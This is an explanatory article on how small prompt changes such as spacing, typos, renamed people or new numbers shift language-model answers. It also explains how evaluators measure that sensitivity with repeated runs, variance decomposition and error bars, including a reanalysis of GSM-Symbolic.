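# How small changes to a prompt alter language-model reasoning, and what this means for reliability

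## How a model reasons in text, and what counts as a small change

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. The text a user gives it is called the prompt. Since at least 2023, researchers have reported that a model's answer can depend on details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the question, such as spacing or people's names.

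Tran (2026) gives an example in *perturber*, a paper on a software library for making such edits. Tran doubled some of the spaces between words in "Which of these objects is opaque?", a question from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With normal spacing, a model correctly ranked the brick wall highest, but with the doubled spaces it ranked the stained glass windows highest. A separate model, acting as judge, rated the two versions equal in meaning. Tran picked the case as an illustration and does not name the model that ranked the choices, which wrote no reasoning. Over all 1,172 questions, the same edit lowered accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points on average. Extra spaces are no reason to change an answer, and explaining why they can change it requires looking at what the model receives in place of words.

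### From prompt to next token

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The question about opaque objects is seven tokens long with normal spacing and nine with the doubled spaces, so two prompts that look almost the same on a page reach the model as different sequences. A typing error can change the sequence more, because it breaks a familiar word into fragments that rarely occur together in ordinary text. Tran also records a wrong answer after "off" replaced "of", a change that left the prompt at 20 tokens.

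The model represents each token by a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and passes the hidden states through a stack of layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes one step of this as

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ))

where x(ℓ) stands for all the hidden states after layer ℓ, and f is what the next layer computes from them and adds. Part of f is attention, which lets the earlier tokens influence the hidden state of a later one. Models have between 6 and about 100 layers, and a difference that enters at one token can grow or fade on the way up. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, followed such differences in Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. They gave it pairs of school maths problems that differed only in people's names or in how a number was written, and at each layer they converted the hidden states into provisional predictions.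 The two versions of a problem drew further apart when the edit spoiled the answer than when it did not: about 1.7 times as far at layer 4, and 9.9 times as far at the last layer.

From the final hidden state the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token it could write next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all candidate tokens, and T is the temperature, which the user or the software sets. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, "+" with a logit of 5.0 and "−" with a logit of 4.9. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%. At 0.1, they are 73.1% and 26.9%, and as T approaches zero, the probability of "+" approaches 100%. Always choosing the most probable token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero. At higher temperatures, the software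 draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts.

Suppose a small edit to the prompt raises the logit of "−" from 4.9 to 5.1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of the two tokens swap, and someone sampling a few answers would hardly notice. Under greedy decoding, the model switches from always writing "+" to always writing "−". Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but at a near-tie, where the top two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change in the logits can change which token the model writes.

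Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, found a real case in Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model. Partway through an answer, the model gave "complete" a probability of 14.4% as the next word and "significant" 12.1%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier, which carried no information about the subject, lowered "complete" to 8.5% and left "significant" at 12.1%, making "significant" the more likely of the two. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit for "complete" went from 0.17 above the logit for "significant" to 0.35 below it.

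### How one token alters what follows

The chosen token goes at the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to choose the next one. If two runs match up to some point and then differ by one token, their inputs differ from there on, so every later probability may differ too.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated this effect in 22 open models. Armstrong gave each model a yes/no question, an answer placed in the model's own turn, and then a different question about the same topic, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Changing the first answer between Yes and No, a difference of exactly one token, shifted the odds of a Yes to the second question. When Armstrong took the conversation with No and substituted the model's internal representation of Yes at that one position, the whole shift reappeared. Because these were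 one-word survey answers, the experiment shows that the feedback exists but not how far it carries in a long solution.

This should matter most in long solutions. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) traces the practice to Wei and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that putting worked examples with their steps in the prompt improves results in arithmetic and other reasoning, and to Kojima and colleagues, who got models to write such steps using a short phrase and no examples. Many newer models write out their reasoning without being asked. If such a model writes "+" instead of "−" in its second line, the wrong total is part of its input when it computes the third. It may also write "wait" and go back over the step, and that token affects later ones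 too. In an experiment from *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), inserting a single "wait" into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, made further "wait" tokens about 100 times as probable.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often a small disturbance reaches the final answer. For each problem in GSM8K, a standard set of school maths questions, they looked for an influential word in the prompt that Qwen-3.5-4B judged irrelevant, blanked out the model's stored record of it, and had the model solve the problem again. In 45.3% of the altered solutions, the first differing word was a number, a logical term or the name of something in the problem, and in 29.4% the reasoning changed in substance. The final answer changed in 23.0%, more often from wrong to right (13.5%) than from right to wrong (4.6%). These changes can't all be attributed to feedback,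 because the word stayed blank throughout the new solution, so its absence could directly affect every later token, and because the method picked words for their influence.

Most tokens a model writes have little effect on its final answer. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions, stopped at each token, and had the model finish the text 200 times from every plausible next token. At most positions the mix of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly, but at a few, called forking points, it jumped, sometimes after a single token. With only a handful of continuations per position, the mix appears to fluctuate throughout the text, and Bigelow and colleagues attribute most of that fluctuation to sampling noise. Small samples can therefore make a model's reasoning look less stable than it is, though this evidence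 comes from two models of 8 billion parameters and fairly short texts. In mathematics, forks tend to occur at inconspicuous tokens. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), a study of competition problems, the most common forking tokens were digits, variables and operators, and on one set of problems 83% of the forks fell inside a key step or right after one.

### Where a change can enter

A perturbation is a small change, deliberate or accidental, to a model's input or internal computation. When a perturbation changes the model's answer, the change is an error only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Whether the correct answer stays the same depends largely on where the change is made.

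A small change to the facts of a problem can change the right answer. If Jessica is six years older than Claire, and Claire will be 20 in two years, then Claire is 18 now and Jessica is 24. If the 20 is changed to 30, the right answer becomes 34, and a model that still answers 24 is wrong. The same is true of a well-known puzzle that asks whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The right answer is bank teller, since a combination can never be more probable than one of its parts. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) contains an altered version that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and reduces the second option to that fact alone. The second option is now right, so a model that gives the familiar answer, bank teller, is wrong.

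Some changes to the facts in a question do not change the correct answer. In an example from *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), a student has one litre of feathers and one litre of iron nails, and the feathers weigh less. Increasing the nails to two litres widens the difference in weight, but the model switches to the answer that the feathers weigh more.

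**The presentation of the problem.** These edits change a problem's wording, spelling or layout, or add an irrelevant sentence, but they keep the facts the same, so the right answer should stay the same too. Han and colleagues swapped names and rewrote expressions such as "$5" as "5 dollars" in 677 problems. Under greedy decoding, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters went from a right answer to a wrong one on 28.8% to 45.1% of the problems. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), whose tests included leading open and commercial models, found that edits of this sort lowered benchmark scores by up to about 21%. That figure is a net fall in score, which is different from the share of problems where a right answer became wrong.

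An irrelevant sentence is a stranger case. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints an example by Shi and colleagues from 2023, who added to the problem about Jessica that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. The answer is still 24. (The sentence also makes the father 14 when Claire was born, which might give a human reader pause.)

Experiments that edit prompts need to check whether an edit has changed the question, because if it has, a new answer may be correct. Tran had a model compare the meaning of texts before and after editing. It judged the meaning unchanged after every layout change, but after only 74% of the edits to individual words, which included typos, synonyms and dropped words. The test used just six source texts, so the percentages are rough.

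**Computer arithmetic.** The logits can shift slightly even when the prompt, and therefore the correct answer, stays the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Using a different type of chip, or processing other users' requests at the same time, can change that order.

Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's hidden states (its internal numbers), as Jiang and colleagues did when they blanked out a word. They can use this method to measure how fast two nearly identical hidden states move apart, a rate expressed by the Lyapunov exponent. The correct answer stays the same because the written question hasn't changed. But a large enough alteration could turn the model's representation of a 3 into that of a 4, and the model would then be solving a different problem.

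### Sensitivity, repeatability, reliability and diversity

Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. Repeatability is whether the same prompt gives the same output when run again. Reliability is whether the model is consistently correct across repeated runs and harmless variations of a task. Diversity is how much the outputs differ when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly. Suppose four models each answer the question about Jessica ten times as written and ten times with the sentence about Claire's father added. The right answer is 24, and a model that doesn't subtract the two years gets 26.

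| Model | Original question | With the added sentence | Sensitivity | Repeatability | Reliability | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 every time, same working | 26 every time, same working | none | full | none | none |
| B | 24 every time, same working | 26 every time, same working | high | full | poor | none |
| C | 24 every time, by several methods | 24 every time, by several methods | none in the answer | full in the answer, low in the text | full | high |
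| D | 24 five times, 26 five times | 24 five times, 26 five times | none on average | poor | poor | some |

Model A is consistent but always wrong. Model C varies its working and is always right, so variation in the reasoning text doesn't have to make the answers less accurate. If a tester asks Model D only once with each version of the prompt, it gives two different answers half the time, and so appears sensitive to a sentence that has no effect on it.

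Accuracy, repeatability and resistance to prompt changes also vary separately in real models. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and ran every version five times at temperature zero. The passage lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points but was about average for the group, whereas Qwen3.7 Max was also among the least affected and was the most accurate. The five models with no reasoning mode became more like model A when the passage was present, as their accuracy fell from 44.3% to 30.4% while their answers became slightly more repeatable. Even at temperature zero, answers were not fully repeatable, and the models averaged between 0.86 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 means the same answer in all five runs.

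Definitions of reliability differ on whether they include correctness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and separated reliability from accuracy. They divide reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on the harm when something fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies these categories to AI systems more widely. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task. The score is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time, and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails, so model A would score 1. They also score whether an agent takes the same path to its result each time.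 A consistent path helps anyone auditing the work, but they accept that it may be less desirable in open-ended creative tasks and let users leave this score out.

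## How the effect of a small change is measured

To measure sensitivity, an experimenter chooses a change, checks that it doesn't alter the correct answer, runs the original and changed prompts with the same settings, scores both sets of answers by the same rule, and compares the differences with those between repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. This last step requires extra runs, and *Brittlebench*, for example, runs each prompt only once. Without this comparison, a model whose answers vary from run to run, like model D above, can look sensitive to any change.

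### Preparing and scoring the prompts

A program can make some changes by applying the same rule to every question, such as adding five quotation marks at each end. Other changes need a second model to rewrite the question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from six benchmarks. They discarded any version that shared more than 80% of its words with the original, because a near copy tests very little, and kept the rest only if other models judged them equivalent to the original. Human annotators agreed with this procedure on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they reviewed.

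*Brittlebench* uses a narrower test. An edit passes if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 applied this test to 2,400 questions with typos, missing short words, or split or merged words, and found only five failures. Some of the failed edits damaged phrases like "greater than" or deleted an "of" or "to" that related two quantities. Tran's pass rate for edits to words is much lower because Tran checked whether the meaning survived, and a question can lose some of its meaning without its answer changing.

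The scoring method can make a model seem more sensitive to prompt wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave the ARC-Challenge science questions to Gemma-2, an open model from 2024, with 12 versions of the instructions. When they counted the answer option with the highest probability as the model's answer, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%. When they had another model compare Gemma-2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation across the 12 versions, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. A carefully written program can score just as consistently. On a set of competition maths problems, scores from software that recognised equivalent expressions varied about as little as those from the judging model.

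### Measures based on right and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in five equivalent wordings, where W1 is the original wording. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

| Question | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | W5 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Q2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Q3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
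| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% |

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original minus the accuracy on a changed version, here 25 points for each of the four rewordings. Where the drops differ, it matters whether a paper reports the average or the largest. *Brittlebench* reports the largest within each group of edits. The spread, the difference between the best and worst accuracy, is also 25 points. The standard deviation across wordings uses all five accuracies, which lie 20, 5, 5, 5 and 5 points from their mean of 55%:

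√((20² + 4 × 5²) / 5) = 10 points

The flip rate is the share of questions that the model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. Q2 and Q3 flip, so the rate is 50%. Adding a sixth wording could make Q1 or Q4 flip too, but Q2 and Q3 would still count as flips. The same model will therefore tend to have a higher flip rate over twelve wordings than over five.

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. The model scores 50% under both W2 and W4, but it gets Q2 right and Q3 wrong under W2, and the reverse under W4. The change in accuracy is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, and here the two are equal. Hua and colleagues had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 versions of the instructions. For 27% of the questions, the marks were not the same under every version.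 On ARC-Challenge the figure was 14%, although Gemma-2's accuracy there barely changed. Hua and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that the instructions hardly matter, which is fair for a benchmark score but less reassuring for someone who asks a single question and relies on the answer.

Faghih and colleagues therefore also measure how often a model answers a question correctly under all five wordings, and how often under at least one. In the example these rates are 25% and 75%, and the flip rate is the difference between them. Two open models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, had almost the same average accuracy over all wordings of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama 3 was right under all five wordings 10.0 percentage points more often than Llama 3.1, but right under at least one wording 9.3 points less often. Llama 3 would therefore be the better choice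 where nobody checks the answers, and Llama 3.1 would be better where a user can spot a wrong answer and reword the question.

People also use benchmarks to rank models, and a change of wording can alter the order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. ρ is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. If the top two of four models swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. *Brittlebench* reports that a single kind of edit changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That count includes swaps between neighbours, and one such swap among six models lowers ρ only to 0.94.

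None of these measures covers the reasoning before the answer. Experiments on hardware also record the divergence point, the first token at which two outputs differ.

### Separating hard questions from sensitivity to wording

The scores in the table vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and a model can answer the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. *Brittlebench* separates these two effects using variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

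Let Y be a score of 0 or 1, pᵢ the share of wordings in which the model gets question i right, and p̄ the overall accuracy. The distance of any score from the overall accuracy has two parts:

Y − p̄ = (Y − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p̄)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within one question, the second part is constant and the first averages zero, so the product averages zero and drops out. The average of (Y − pᵢ)² within a question is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a score that is 1 in a share pᵢ of cases. Averaging over all the questions gives

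Var(Y) = mean of (pᵢ − p̄)² + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = V_item + V_prompt

In the example, p̄ is 0.55 and the four values of pᵢ are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0:

V_item = (0.45² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.55²) / 4 = 0.1475

V_prompt = (0 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0) / 4 = 0.10

The total is 0.2475, which equals 0.55 × 0.45, as it must for scores of 0 and 1. Brittleness is V_prompt divided by the total, or about 0.40. This is a share of the variance, not the share of answers that change, so it also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. A model that got every question right in exactly four wordings out of five would have 80% accuracy and a brittleness of 1, because V_item would be zero.

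### Repeated runs as a control

A model whose accuracy doesn't depend on wording could produce the same table. Suppose that, under every wording, it always gets Q1 right and Q4 wrong, and has an 80% chance of getting Q2 right and a 40% chance of getting Q3 right. If an experimenter runs each wording once, the spread will be 25 points or more about 94% of the time, and Q2 and Q3 will both flip about 61% of the time. V_prompt will average 0.08, close to the 0.10 in the table.

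A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could also produce the table, with every difference in it due to the wording. One run of each wording can't distinguish this model from the first. If the experimenter runs every wording again, this model will reproduce the table exactly, while the first will probably produce a different one.

With several runs of each wording, the variance has three parts. Let qᵢⱼ be the share of runs in which the model gets question i right in wording j. Then

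Var(Y) = V_item + V_wording + V_run

V_item is the same as before. V_wording is the variance of qᵢⱼ across the wordings of a question, averaged over the questions. V_run is the average of qᵢⱼ(1 − qᵢⱼ), the variation that remains when neither the question nor the wording changes. With only one run per wording, V_prompt contains both V_wording and V_run, so *Brittlebench* treats V_prompt as an upper limit on the effect of the edits.

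Suppose the experimenter runs each wording ten times. Q1 is always right and Q4 always wrong. Q2 is right 10, 9, 8, 4 and 9 times in the five wordings, and Q3 is right 6, 3, 3, 6 and 2 times. The averages for each question are the same as in the original table, but most of what looked like an effect of wording turns out to be chance:

| Cause of the flips | V_item | V_wording | V_run |
|---|---|---|---|
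| Chance alone | 0.1475 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Wording alone | 0.1475 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both, as in the ten runs | 0.1475 | 0.018 | 0.082 |

The wording now accounts for 7% of the total variance instead of 40%. Even 7% is probably too high, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of each qᵢⱼ. If the wording had no effect, V_wording would still average about 0.008.

Chance also inflates the spread. If a model's benchmark score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of five runs will differ by about 4.7 points on average, and the best and worst of ten by about 6.2.

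In real models, wording usually has an effect beyond chance. Faghih and colleagues gave four models up to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks, in seven wordings, and sampled five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little to compare. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, answers from Qwen-3 8B, an open model from 2025, differed in correctness in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. Two independent answers with the same chance p of being right differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. Halving the two percentages therefore gives a V_run of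 about 0.033 and a total variance of about 0.086. The difference, about 0.053, is V_wording, so wording accounted for more of the variance than chance did.

A model can give consistent answers each time a prompt is repeated and still be sensitive to small changes in its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose lists of important genes from the same data. Two similar prompts each gave very stable lists when repeated, but the lists differed between the prompts. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been right to answer them differently. Measuring sensitivity therefore requires repeated runs to rule out chance and a check that the prompts set the same task.

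How much chance matters depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original a model's ideas were, while differences between runs of the same model accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% and differences between runs for 34%.

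Setting the temperature to zero does not replace this control. In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, repeated greedy runs still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Miller (2024) also warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature changes what the experiment measures, because when right and wrong answers are nearly tied, greedy decoding makes the result always right or always wrong.

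Wang (2025) shows in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that it is better to estimate the variation between runs from individual questions than from overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate based on how each question's answers varied. An experimenter who keeps only the overall scores therefore loses most of the information about variation between runs.

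### Sampling error and error bars

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a different score. The standard error measures this uncertainty. For a single run of n unrelated questions scored 0 or 1, with accuracy p, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy should contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Here it runs from about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes 400 questions.

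This calculation is for estimating how the model would do on similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency, distinguishes this from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, which has a smaller error because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. A claim that a model is sensitive to typos in general needs the larger error.

When both versions contain the same questions, comparing the results question by question is often more precise. Suppose accuracy on 100 questions falls from 80% to 72%. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the 8-point drop has a standard error of 6.0 points. If eight questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the paired standard error is only 2.7 points, and the drop is very unlikely to be chance. If 18 got worse and 10 got better, the paired standard error is 5.2 points, and chance could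 easily explain the drop. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison can statistically distinguish two typical models only if their scores differ by about 11 points. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

Asking 100 questions in five wordings produces 500 answers, but not 500 independent pieces of evidence. If a model doesn't know a fact, it will probably get every wording of the question wrong. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies a correction from survey research called the design effect:

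design effect = 1 + r(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per question and r is how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical answers. In the worked example, r is roughly 0.6. With five wordings, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 answers are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 if the experimenter wrongly treats all 500 as independent. Adding more wordings cannot bring the standard error below 3.1 points, so reducing it further requires new questions.

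Miller found that treating related questions as independent understated the standard error in real evaluations. MGSM consists of 250 school maths questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large.

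The simplest remedy is to reduce each question to one number before calculating the standard error. In the worked example, accuracy drops from the original wording to the average of the four rewordings by 0 points for Q1, 25 for Q2, 75 for Q3 and 0 for Q4. The average drop is 25 points, with a standard error of about 18 points. Four questions are far too few to show that rewording made this model worse, even if repeated runs ruled out random variation in its answers as the cause of these drops.

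Official guidance now recommends much of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to run each question several times, report standard errors or intervals, and record the settings and full outputs. It also recommends a power analysis to calculate how many questions an experiment needs to detect an effect of a given size. The document builds on a draft that NIST released for public comment in January 2026 through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

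Error bars from a single prompt wording can mislead. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied scores from a judging model and found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew. These intervals leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. More data therefore makes the interval narrower, but it stays centred on the result for one judge and one prompt.

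Testing several wordings need not require more model answers. Faghih and colleagues tested two wordings on half of the questions, which takes as many answers as testing one wording on all of them. On all but the smallest benchmark, this estimated average accuracy across wordings about as precisely as a conventional run estimates accuracy with a single wording.

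## School maths problems with new numbers or an added sentence

Changing the numbers in a school maths problem changes the answer but not the method, so someone who understands the problem should do about as well on the new version. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 language models this way. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each. Most models scored lower on the variants, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. Later analyses disputed how large the drops were and what caused them.

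### Turning a question into a template

In one of the questions, a woman gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to a given figure. To find how many balls were in the tube, the solver has to add up the other toys and subtract the sum from the total. The template leaves the woman's name and the numbers blank, and a program fills them in from set ranges.

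| | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total | Bouncy balls (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant from the dataset | 71 | 47 | 30 | 238 | 90 |
| Invented variant | 25 | 60 | 35 | 260 | 140 |
| Range for variants | 5–100 | 5–100 | 5–100 | 100–500 | 85–200 |

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) records how Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small open model from 2023, answered the variant with 71 blocks. The model added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total, 238, from that sum, rather than the sum from the total, and concluded that the problem contained an error. An accuracy score counts the answer as wrong but doesn't distinguish the mistake in addition from the mistake in method.

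The 5,000 variants make up 50 sets, each with one variant of every question. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked examples before each question and used greedy decoding, except with OpenAI's o1 models, which didn't allow it. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, answered 53% of the original questions correctly but averaged 41.4% on the variants, and Google's Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% to 79.1%. GPT-4o hardly changed (95% to 94.9%), and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, went from 96% to 92.7%. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that every model's accuracy dropped, but three of the 25 models in their full table improved.

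Some of the most extreme changes in that table are probably errors. Llama3-8b gained 13.6 percentage points and Gemma-7b lost 24.4, but each has exactly the same variant score and standard deviation as its instruction-tuned version, which had extra training in following instructions. When Długosz and colleagues reran these models, Llama3-8b lost 7.6 points and Gemma-7b lost 0.3, while the instruction-tuned versions scored within 5 points of the 2024 figures.

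Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a longer version the price falls again after 25 minutes, and the longest version adds a discount on bills over $10. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two, while o1-preview scored 95.4% with one and 94.0% with two. The extra clauses add steps to the solution, so the drops show that Gemma2-9b-it is less accurate on harder problems and are not evidence that it is sensitive to harmless changes.

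### Variation from one set of variants to another

Scores also varied among the 50 sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The best and worst of 50 random scores usually lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 13 and 15 points here, so these gaps are unremarkable, though Mirzadeh and colleagues found them striking.

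Researchers disagree about whether these standard deviations are surprising for a model that reasons. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), treat each answer as an independent event with the same chance of being right. At 79.1% accuracy, scores on sets of 100 questions would then have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is more than Gemma2-9B showed. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison, because a pupil should get every variant of a question right or every variant wrong, depending on whether they understand it. On their view, the score should barely change from set to set. Ivanova and colleagues answer that both people and models make arithmetic slips even when they choose the right method.

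In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, real models often departed from the all-or-nothing pattern. Gemma-2-9b-it's answers flipped between right and wrong on 58% of the templates, counting the original question and its 50 variants. Phi-2's flipped on 84%, and those of gemma-2-27b-it, the largest model in the rerun, on 44%. Rates over 51 versions aren't comparable with flip rates over five wordings, but the answers clearly depend on the particular names and numbers as well as the type of problem.

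To separate the two, Mirzadeh and colleagues made versions in which only the names changed. Scores varied less than with new numbers and averaged much closer to the score on the original questions. Even so, Gemma2-9B got some questions right with the original names and wrong with others. The arithmetic is identical, and greedy decoding leaves little run-to-run variation, so these changed answers show sensitivity to form. The average score falls little because some other answers go from wrong to right. Han and colleagues, whose edits to names and number formats were described earlier, found similar changes in other models of about the same size.

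### Testing whether the drops are real

A drop in average accuracy needs a different test. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 variant scores, and found significant differences for most models. But a score from 100 questions is uncertain (a score of 87% has a standard error of 3.4 points). The critique in ICLR Blogposts allowed for this uncertainty and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of those four results come from the suspect figures for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b. Mirzadeh and colleagues later accepted that their results are not significant under the critique's assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

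The critique had only overall scores to work with, so it had to treat the original questions and the variants as unrelated. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. They had a result for every question, and could compare each original with its own variants using a mixed-effects logistic model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + uₜ

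Here p is the probability that a language model answers correctly, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The random intercept, uₜ, describes how easy template t is for that model, and the method assumes these intercepts follow a bell curve centred on zero. The effect of being a variant, b, is the same for every template. The method is called "mixed" because it combines a fixed effect, b, with random ones. Without uₜ, the equation would treat the 50 variants of a question as unrelated.

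The odds ratio, e^b, is the odds of a correct answer on a variant divided by the odds on the original. For Phi-2 it was 0.23, so an 80% chance of answering an original question correctly (odds of 4) would fall to 48% on a variant (odds of 0.92). Templates differed even more. For Phi-2, a template one standard deviation easier than another had about 12 times the odds of a correct answer.

To find out how much b depended on the choice of questions, Długosz and colleagues drew 2,000 new collections of templates for each model from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation to each one. If the fitted values of b fall on both sides of zero fairly often, the data can't establish whether the variants were harder. The p-value is twice the share of these values on the less common side of zero.

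Eight of the 20 models had a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. But even if the variants were no harder for any of the models, 20 tests would produce about one such result on average. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini had the second smallest, 0.013, which became 0.25. Only Phi-2's drop, of 20.3 points, remained significant.

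The other 19 models may still have been affected. Accuracy was lower on the variants for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop was 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 7.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant even before the correction, so a test with 100 templates can easily miss a drop of that size. The critique in ICLR Blogposts also analysed the models together, using one from each family so that closely related models weren't counted twice, and found weak evidence of a general decline. A general decline is hard to explain by chance in individual models, but it could come from something that affects them all, such as original questions leaking into their training data or the variants being slightly harder.

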